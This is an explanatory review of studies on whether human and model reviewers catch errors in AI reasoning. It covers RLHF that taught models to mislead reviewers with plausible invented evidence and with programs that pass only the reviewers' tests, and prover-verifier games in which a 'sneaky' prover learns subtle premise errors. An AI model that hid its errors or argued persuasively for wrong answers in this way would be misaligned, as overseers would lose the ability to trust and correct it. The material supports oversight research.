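| FP | Wrong | Accepted | 0 | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | 0 | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| FN | Right | Rejected | 1 | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| TP | Right | Accepted | 1 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| v_bal | | | 0.5 | 0.854 | 0.823 |

A reviewer who accepts everything judges all the right answers correctly and misjudges all the wrong ones, so the average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Rejecting everything or tossing a coin gives the same average. The FP cell matters most for safety because it holds the wrong answers that look right until someone reads the reasoning.

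Most of the results with this score come from language models acting as reviewers. Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and compared them with people in one study. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test in mathematics and English each judged eight answers to competition-style problems shown alone and eight shown with their justification. They had a few minutes for each and no scratch paper or calculator. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification.

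The difference between the students' two percentages is too small to show that the justifications did harm or good. Each of the 19 students gave eight verdicts per condition, so the percentages represent 127 and 123 correct verdicts out of 152. The students were good enough at this kind of problem to do well unaided, which left the justifications little to add. The three models, which had to answer at once, rose from 55.0% with the answer alone to 84.8% with the justification.

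Zhu and colleagues tested whether models can stand in for human reviewers by measuring how well their verdicts agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the justification was shown, agreement was 0.50. That is moderate by most conventions, though Zhu and colleagues call it high. The figure also comes from one kind of mathematics and from reviewers who were good at it.

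### Accurate models and persuasive mistakes

Zhu and colleagues used the model reviewers to score seven systems released in 2024 and 2025. The more accurate systems tended to score lower. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 78% and scored 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 96% and scored 0.569. Nearly all the gap in scores came from wrong answers. When DeepSeek-V3 gave a wrong answer that the baseline reviewer had already accepted, its justification led to the right verdict only 7% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick was one exception to the pattern. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it solved 90% and had the highest score of the seven, 0.833.

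Part of this may be due to the difficulty of the problems rather than how the models explain themselves. A system that solves 96% of the problems fails mostly on the difficult ones, where mistakes are harder to see however clear the explanation is. Sorting answers by the baseline verdict corrects for difficulty only roughly. The reviewers were also small models that had to judge answers with the justification in view, without working anything out first, and a stronger reviewer might have caught more. The finding is best taken as a warning that greater accuracy doesn't automatically make the remaining errors easier to catch.

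The effect of training on raters' preferences is clearer because each model is compared with earlier versions of itself. Zhu and colleagues followed Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, another small open model, on four sets of questions. The average score over the two wrong-answer cells fell in all eight combinations of model and question set. But v_bal as a whole fell in only two, both on GSM8K. It rose in the other six because the reviewers accepted many more of the right answers that the baseline reviewer had rejected.

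The justifications seem to have become more convincing for right and wrong answers alike. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removes cues that used to reveal errors. Difficulty may be a cause here as well, since Tulu went from solving 66% of the GSM8K problems to 82% in this stage, and its remaining mistakes were presumably on harder ones. No people took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether human reviewers become more accepting in the same way, which the persuasion experiments address.

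### Rewriting that helps

Presentation may not be the main obstacle to catching errors, since rewriting justifications more clearly did not reliably help in one study. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite solutions as numbered steps, in a formal style or in simpler language, always with the same final answer. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the score for all three small models tested, by up to 0.080. Results on other questions were mixed. Making the model sound unsure when its confidence was low usually helped by less than 0.02, because the models' confidence was often not low when they were wrong.

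Two methods worked better, and both added new information. The first, reflect-and-rephrase, has a model compare the solution with several other attempts at the same question, note where they disagree and rewrite the solution so that the doubtful steps stand out. This raised the score for every model on both sets of mathematics problems, by 0.024 to 0.083. It did not help reliably with factual questions, where several attempts can repeat the same false belief and so show no disagreement.

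For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used oracle-rephrase. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim in the justification, and the rewritten text includes a visible note wherever a claim is false or impossible to verify. The gains ranged from 0.026 to 0.086 on two question sets. The reader is relying partly on the stronger model's judgment here. As with the maze path that turned blue, the system that finds the error could correct the answer instead.

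The reviewers in all of these results were AI models, so nobody knows yet how much either method would help a person. Both methods work on text the model has already written, whereas prover-verifier training changes the model.

### Why the studies disagree

Plain steps ranked first in Lim and colleagues' study and last in Zhou and colleagues' study. Both findings can be right, because one study varied the content of the reasoning and the other varied how it was displayed. A short, plain solution might well work best in an interactive window, but neither study tested that combination.

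Readers of plain steps also performed very differently in the two studies, naming the faulty step 95.5% of the time in the first and 66.1% in the second. The first figure leaves almost no room for another format to do better. Lim's readers chose from a list of about four steps and had several versions of the same problem to compare, and the percentage excluded those who could not decide. Zhou's readers had longer solutions and nine kinds of error, some of which, such as a missing step, leave no false statement to point to.

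The source of an error probably matters as much as its type. A miscalculation that a researcher inserts into a sound solution tends to conflict with the lines around it. A model's own mistake is more often a misreading at the start that is consistent with every later line, like the interest charge in the borrower's loan. Of the three studies that compared formats, only Schröppel's had people judge mistakes the model had made on its own, and readers in both groups did badly. Llama 3.3 70B solves about 95% of these problems, so the ones it fails are probably unusually tricky or ambiguous.

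The ranking may reverse for long traces. People can follow four steps without a plan or diagram, so adding one can just give them more to read. In a trace of 97 steps, much of the work is finding the part that matters, and a display that shows which steps the answer depends on could greatly reduce that work. This is a guess, because none of these studies counted how many errors people caught in long traces with and without such help.

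People's preferences don't reliably show which format helps them find errors. The students in Zhou's study rated ordinary text lowest and also did worst with it, but Schröppel's participants preferred the format with which they caught, if anything, fewer mistakes. A tidy layout makes an argument easier to follow, so readers may feel they have checked a wrong argument when they have only followed it.

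## How training makes reasoning easier or harder to check

A developer can also influence the reasoning during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can depend only on whether the final answer is correct, on whether a reviewer would approve of the solution, or on whether a weaker model can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Researchers have tried all three and had people judge the results.

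### Rewarding only the correct answer

If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in training favours readable steps. Training will reinforce a habit that raises accuracy, such as solving the same problem several times in a row, even if it makes the solution tedious or baffling.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems with known answers. Its accuracy rose a good deal, but its solutions grew longer because it worked through each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length allowed.

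Contractors then had 45 seconds, with no calculator or scratch paper, to judge each solution from the starting model, from step 3,000 and from step 7,000. They reliably told the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but they were slower with the later solutions and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a reviewer is most useful.

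The size of this decline probably depends on the set-up. The starting model had learned from derivations written by people, so its solutions were already easy to read. Kirchner and colleagues also say they could have stopped training at a less accurate but more legible point, though they knew of no principled way to choose one.

### Rewarding what reviewers approve

People who rate whole solutions can reward clear steps as well as right answers. They can also reward steps that merely look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

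The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a short program to solve an algorithmic problem. Having a person judge every training attempt would have cost too much, so they used substitutes. For the reading task, they trained two reward models to predict human judgments. One learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.

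Human reviewers then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which. The reading group had 35 members, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question. The programming group had ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had used a trial round to drop careless or inaccurate reviewers from both groups, and they paid reviewers more for correct verdicts.

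| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The reviewers had not become lazier, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

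In the reading task, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in the three minutes reviewers had. They therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Before the model received this training, their error rate was only somewhat below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. After training with the task-specific reward, it was above 50%. Before training, many arguments for wrong answers contained contradictions or irrelevant quotations. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible.

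The programming reviewers could run the code, and they were misled too. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. One of these passed every test the reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The reviewers therefore relied more on tests, the kind of check the training had taught the model to pass.

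When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead of on approval, reviewers accepted far fewer wrong outputs. Reviewers' confidence also matched the truth better when they checked programs. On reading questions they were often unsure, because the model had learned to pick better answers without learning to argue for them. The contrast with OpenAI's arithmetic solutions makes sense because a test runs the program itself, so rewarding correctness improves the text that the reviewer reads. In arithmetic, the reward applies to the final number, and the steps above it can get worse.

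### The dispute over the approval experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll question how far that paper's result applies to ordinary training. They found that the training code for the reading task cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, what remained was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The model in training could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward models could not recognise it. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the model settled on one letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

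They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again, most of this gain disappeared, but accuracy still did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems to depend on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. They found a milder form of the same problem in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. A tight limit on output length may also have encouraged dense programs.

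Wen and colleagues said they limited the information intentionally, because human raters often cannot check long documents. That is true of some raters, and those who cannot consult the source can only reward how an argument sounds, but other raters have the source and time to use it. The reviewers did accept more wrong answers from these models, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to what approval training usually does. Zhu and colleagues found that small models' wrong answers became harder to catch after preference training, which gives the concern some separate support, although their reviewers were language models.

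### A weaker model as the reader

The third kind of reward comes from a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores them. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game from a 2021 proposal by Anil and others, hoping that solutions a small model could judge reliably would also be easier for people to judge.

Their two conditions for a checkable prover, completeness and soundness, can be stated exactly. The prover's solution to problem x is π(x). The verifier gives a solution z a score v(x, z), from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right). The value c(x, z) is 1 if the solution's final answer is correct and 0 if not.

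- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same family of models and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Testing soundness requires attempts to fool the verifier, so the game gives the prover two roles. The prover tries to write solutions that the verifier will accept, correct ones in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role.

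Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, both conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover responds as well as it can. The main step is that if a wrong solution still scored above zero, the sneaky prover could do better by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. Real models match the proof's assumptions only loosely, and no one can guarantee that training will find such an equilibrium.

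The theorem does not by itself guarantee readable steps. A verifier that already had every answer would meet both conditions even if the prover wrote gibberish followed by the right number. The prover is under pressure to write clearly because the verifier is too small to solve the problems alone.

### One round of the game

The researchers first split the problems into two halves, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Each round starts with the verifier. For each problem in its half, it receives correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. These working scores, written V, can be any number. If a correct solution gets V₊ and a wrong one V₋, the verifier's implied probability that it has ranked them properly is

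1 / (1 + e^(−(V₊ − V₋))).

Scores of 2 and 0, for example, give a probability of 88%. Training raises this probability, and a small penalty keeps scores from drifting away from zero. In the first round, the wrong solutions contain the prover's natural mistakes.

The prover trains next, using scores from the verifier, which stays fixed during this step. The prover is a single model with two prompts, one for a helpful role and one for a sneaky role. In the sneaky role, its task is to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly to make a study aid. The prover writes a batch of solutions for each problem and role, and the researchers compare each solution's score with the batch average. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. For a solution above the average, the size of the reward is the difference between its score and the average. The reward is positive if the solution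 suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and negative if it does not.

OpenAI illustrates the training with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Suppose a batch contains four solutions with the invented scores below.

| Final answer | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
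|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 45 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 75 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

This verifier mistakenly gave its highest score to a wrong solution. That solution earns the highest reward in the sneaky role, so the model will produce more like it in that role, but it earns the lowest reward in the helpful role. The third solution is correct but loses a point in the helpful role because the verifier gave it a low score.

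The answer 36 comes from a real first-round sneaky solution, which correctly works out that Shawna is 9 but then states that 5 × 9 is 36. The round ends once the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful role's correct ones. The researchers then add the new solutions, with their true labels, to the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original state. A verifier trained on many multiplication errors like this one is harder to fool with another, so the sneaky role has to find a different kind of flaw.

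By the third round, a sneaky solution to the same problem calculates 3 × 5 = 15 for Shawna and 5 × 15 = 75 for her father. Both products are right, but the solution uses the father's multiple for Shawna, and a reader can find that mistake only by going back to the question. The error is now in the premise rather than the arithmetic, as in the borrower's loan. Another sneaky solution from the third round has a less subtle flaw, giving November 11 days.

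The helpful solutions changed less. The starting model gave Shawna's age and her father's in two short lines. After five rounds, the helpful version worked through the three people in order and repeated the relevant fact from the question before each calculation. No one had told the model to do this, and the reward had no term for format.

### When the verifier learns the wrong lesson

The rule that gives −1 to every unconvincing solution helps keep the helpful and sneaky roles from developing recognisably different styles. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that gave the verifier's score if the solution suited the role and a fixed penalty if it did not. Under that reward, the styles diverged, and a very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training. The verifier could therefore score well by recognising the role without checking any mathematics. With the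 main reward, the same classifier could separate the roles almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers whose initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable when the fraction was a ten-thousandth. One solution from that run answers the question about Shawna's father with a page of filler about "useful concepts" and a total of 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

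Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They acknowledge that training might have worked in both cases with better settings. Another possible reason for the unreadable solutions is that a large verifier can fill in missing steps, so the prover loses little by leaving them out. If so, the best verifier for training would depend on what the human reader knows, but nobody has tested this yet.

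### What human reviewers gained

In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions from the starting model, the answer-only model and the helpful prover after different rounds. The time limit was again 45 seconds, and each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 records in all.

As the rounds went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved far more problems. The game thus avoided the loss of legibility that answer-only training had caused.

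The researchers used only problems for which they had both correct and incorrect solutions. As a model improves, the problems it still sometimes fails tend to be harder, which could by itself make an accurate model's solutions harder to judge. This effect is unlikely to explain the main result, because the helpful prover also became more accurate, yet the contractors judged its solutions more reliably.

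The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors who had one minute per solution judged sneaky solutions from later rounds less accurately. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning would have made the contractors more accurate, so it cannot explain the decline, but fatigue could. GPT-4's grading offers some independent support. It rated short portions of the sneaky solutions separately. In later rounds, the portions were sounder on average but the worst portion of each solution stayed bad, so the flaws became more concentrated.

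These results all concern people who had the knowledge to check the reasoning but were short of time. Most adults can solve a grade-school word problem in a few minutes, so the time limit was the main obstacle. A contractor who reaches the line 5 × 9 = 36 knows that it is wrong. The results provide little evidence about readers who can't tell whether a drug dose or a legal rule is right.

The method also needs known answers to label solutions for the verifier and to decide which of the prover's solutions fit their role. For a legal opinion or a medical judgment, finding enough trusted answers may be too expensive or impossible. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write legibly on questions with known answers will also do so on questions without them, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

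### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that are easy to check. OpenAI says training with a prover-verifier game kept half of the accuracy gained by answer-only training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with answer-only training.

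The more legible model may be no better for someone who only wants correct answers. In 100 answers, the more accurate model gets 20 wrong and the more legible one gets 40 wrong. Reviewers would have to miss half as large a share of the errors with the legible model to let through the same number. OpenAI reported nearly twice as many reviewer errors after answer-only training, which suggests a ratio close to that, assuming that missed errors and false alarms increased alike. Roughly as many wrong answers would then get past reviewers with either model, and users of the legible model would have more rejected answers to replace. The legible model has a clearer advantage when the reviewers' verdicts themselves matter, for instance because a company will train its next model on them.

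The legibility tax may also be higher than necessary. The helpful and sneaky roles shared one model, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this lowered the helpful role's accuracy toward the end of each round. The prover also used the same written steps both to find the answer and to convince the verifier. The researchers suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

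### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a small verifier and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator tries to argue for a wrong answer. Rounds of training alternate as before.

They also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept every translation whose answer is correct, but the model no longer has to be correct on every problem. This standard is more natural because a system can make some mistakes and still explain its correct answers well.

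They used small open models, with Llama 2 7B as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Accuracy on 1,024 grade-school math test problems was as follows:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative because the model in that game had to write its proof without working privately first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

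They didn't test the translations on people. They report that the text generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Schröppel's self-contained steps were also well structured and did not help readers catch mistakes.

The important case for a reviewer is when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, and the translator has to present the wrong answer. In training, a convincing translation of a wrong answer loses reward, which should discourage it. However, a translation that scores below its group's average loses a fixed 2 points, which in groups of four is more than a convincing translation can lose. The reward therefore gives the translator little reason to make a wrong answer look doubtful. Whether its translations expose or hide the solver's mistakes is still unknown.

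Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. A translation can meet this standard without describing how the solver reached that answer, so a company studying how its model behaves would still need to read the solver's own reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues see a benefit in leaving the solver's reasoning alone, because pressure to make it presentable might teach a model to hide its intentions.

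### How legible recent models are

The answer-only model in OpenAI's experiment ended up writing near-gibberish, but the reasoning models of 2025 did not show the same decline on the tests Emmons and colleagues ran. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. The averages below are percentages of the top score.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
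| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

A legibility score of 4 means that the user can easily follow the whole trace and that it is all in their language. A score of 2 means that parts make no sense or that the trace mixes languages. No trace scored below 2, and the usual complaints were repetition and convoluted structure. A coverage score of 2 means that several important steps are missing. Some GPT-OSS traces never supported the final answer, and some DeepSeek-R1 traces lacked most of the calculations.

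Emmons and colleagues tested the grader by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense cut the traces' legibility scores to half or less, and removing steps lowered their coverage scores. The grader can detect crude damage, but it did not have to judge whether answers were right, as the contractors did. The rubric even gives full coverage to a multiple-choice trace that states the answer was a random guess, which discloses how the answer was chosen but gives a reviewer nothing to check.

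Emmons and colleagues warn that new training rewards or model designs could make reasoning less readable, for example if models did more of it in internal numbers instead of words. Semafor's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is partly unreadable suggests that this has begun.

The coverage score also depends on the user's expertise, because the rubric counts a step as missing only if someone with that expertise would need it. Many of the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, which are hard even for specialists, and test questions have no real user whose knowledge the grader could consider. A trace may deserve full marks because a chemist could fill in every small gap, even though a patient or a manager could not follow the steps.

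## When shown reasoning leads reviewers to accept wrong answers

A patient who cannot follow a page of chemistry may still find it impressive. That reaction makes some sense when a person wrote the page, because someone who knew no chemistry would have trouble writing it. A language model can write an equally fluent page in support of a right or wrong answer, so its fluency is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

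Convincing reasoning is weaker evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers often come with it too. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and argues convincingly for 95% of its right answers. If it also argues convincingly for 30% of its wrong answers, a reader who finds the argument convincing should be 93% sure of the answer. If it does so for 90% of them, the reader should be only 81% sure, barely more than before reading the argument. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training models on reviewers' approval made convincing arguments for wrong answers more common.

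### Tone, framing and the feeling of being helped

Tone alone can make readers less critical. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) hired 800 online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person read one AI judgment about whether the conduct in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning and varied its tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Confident wording lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. For example, if half the readers reported an error in the neutral version, about 38% would report one in the confident version.

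Those reports include false alarms, so confident wording may have made people less critical of both sound and flawed reasoning. The wording barely changed their agreement with the AI's verdict.

The type of error mattered more than the tone. Readers reported an error in 69% of the arguments that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out a necessary premise, compared with 15.5% of the sound arguments. Someone who follows an argument as written can see a contradiction in the text but has little reason to look for a missing premise. Detailed working can similarly draw attention away from the case itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which seeing how a model reached its prediction made people less likely to notice large errors, because they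 concentrated on the model's reasoning.

Readers also can't rely on their sense that the reasoning helped. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw the raw reasoning trace accepted 87% of the answers when they called the trace helpful, and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. However, they rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

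### A hiring task with one fact hidden from the AI

Persuasion can also affect reviewers who know something that the AI does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people recruited on Prolific to act as hiring managers. A formula decided which candidates were worth hiring, based on ratings from 1 to 5 for personality fit (weighted 1.5), experience (1.2) and education (1). Participants had to work out what mattered from ten past decisions.

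In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only the ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not see it. In every round, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final, and never learned which ones were correct.

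One group saw a message that the AI was thinking, then only the recommendation. A second group also saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all reached the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 rounds | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 rounds | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
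| Accuracy gained between the two halves (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In the second half, all three groups agreed with the AI less often and made many more correct decisions, which shows that they used their extra knowledge. But the groups that saw reasoning disagreed with the AI less, and their accuracy improved less. Chance would not readily explain either difference. The effect is small for any one person, because a difference of four percentage points in agreement is less than one decision in 20 rounds.

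The accuracy figures probably overstate how much knowledge went unused. Each is the second-half score minus the first-half score, and Chen, Gao and Liang say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when participants and the AI had the same information. A group that starts higher gains less even if it ends at the same level. The higher agreement in the second half is more direct evidence, because participants then knew that the AI lacked the most important rating.

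The longer reasoning persuaded people no more than the shorter version did. Showing some reasoning may therefore matter more than how much effort it seems to involve. However, both versions appeared word by word, which may have made even the short one look effortful.

The task was artificial, because a real interviewer's impression of a candidate doesn't come as a number with a fixed weight. The participants were also not professional recruiters. Chen, Gao and Liang suggest that experts might resist the AI more because they trust their own knowledge, or less if its reasoning uses the jargon of their field.

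### Separating right advice from wrong advice

Explanations can make a team of a person and an AI more accurate without helping the person catch errors. If the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person defer to it will improve the team's accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier experiments that seemed to favour explanations, where the AI alone would have been more accurate than the team.

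Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 crowdworkers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Everyone who received the AI's advice also saw its confidence. Some of them were also given an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

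On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighting. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers prepared the arguments for the logic questions themselves, adapting explanations of the correct answers from a test-preparation book and writing equally polished ones for the wrong answers.

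Language models can now produce such arguments on demand. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited on Prolific judged whether claims were true. People had written the claims to fool fact-checkers. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw the claim with a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

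Overall, readers of ChatGPT's explanations were 74% accurate and took about one minute per claim, while readers of the passages were 73% accurate and took two and a half minutes. But when ChatGPT was wrong, readers of its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for readers of the passages and 49% for people who saw only the claim. Many readers of the explanations said that the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted a passage, or that they knew nothing about the subject, so they trusted ChatGPT.

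The comparison with the claim alone doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because ChatGPT's explanation also contained its verdict. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the AI's advice and only some people an explanation. Their 240 participants judged whether the asking prices in German used-car listings were reasonable. All had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none worked in the trade. GPT-5.1 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on 75% of them.

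The table shows how often people reached the correct verdict when the AI was right and when it was wrong, in these two studies and in Palod and colleagues' exam study. The last column averages the two rates, so that simply trusting the AI more does not raise the average.

| Study and what people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: claim only | 61% | 49% | 55% |
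| With ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 61% |
| Mishra and colleagues: advice only | 69.9% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| With an explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | 56.2% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.1% |
| With the raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.5% |
| With an argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% |

(For Mishra and colleagues, the rows combine people who saw one overall assessment with people who also saw two partial ones.)

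In the car study, explanations clearly made people accept right advice more often. People also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a moderate fall to a slight rise. Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three points because three quarters of the advice was right. Even the most accurate group reached only 66.9%, so people would have done better by following the AI every time.

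People also took agreement between two assessments as confirmation. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When these agreed, people accepted right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement made the overall advice no more likely to be right. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily contain the same mistake.

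With raw traces, acceptance of right answers rose by nearly 15 points, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 54%. These results are more favourable than Palod and colleagues suggest when they conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided arguments, which another model wrote afterwards, fit that conclusion better. Each group had 25 people and gave about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so a difference of four points between groups is too small to interpret.

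### What the text reveals about the system

Reviewers can also go wrong by treating shown reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer. In Palod and colleagues' study, people said in 83% of cases that the argument written afterwards helped them understand how the AI had arrived at its answer, even though that argument played no part in producing it. They said the same of the actual trace in only 56.5% of cases.

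Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influence later ones. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on grade-school maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed substantially, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked one sentence and listed four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it. Participants also saw how the marked sentence would begin without that influence.

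Participants averaged 29%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

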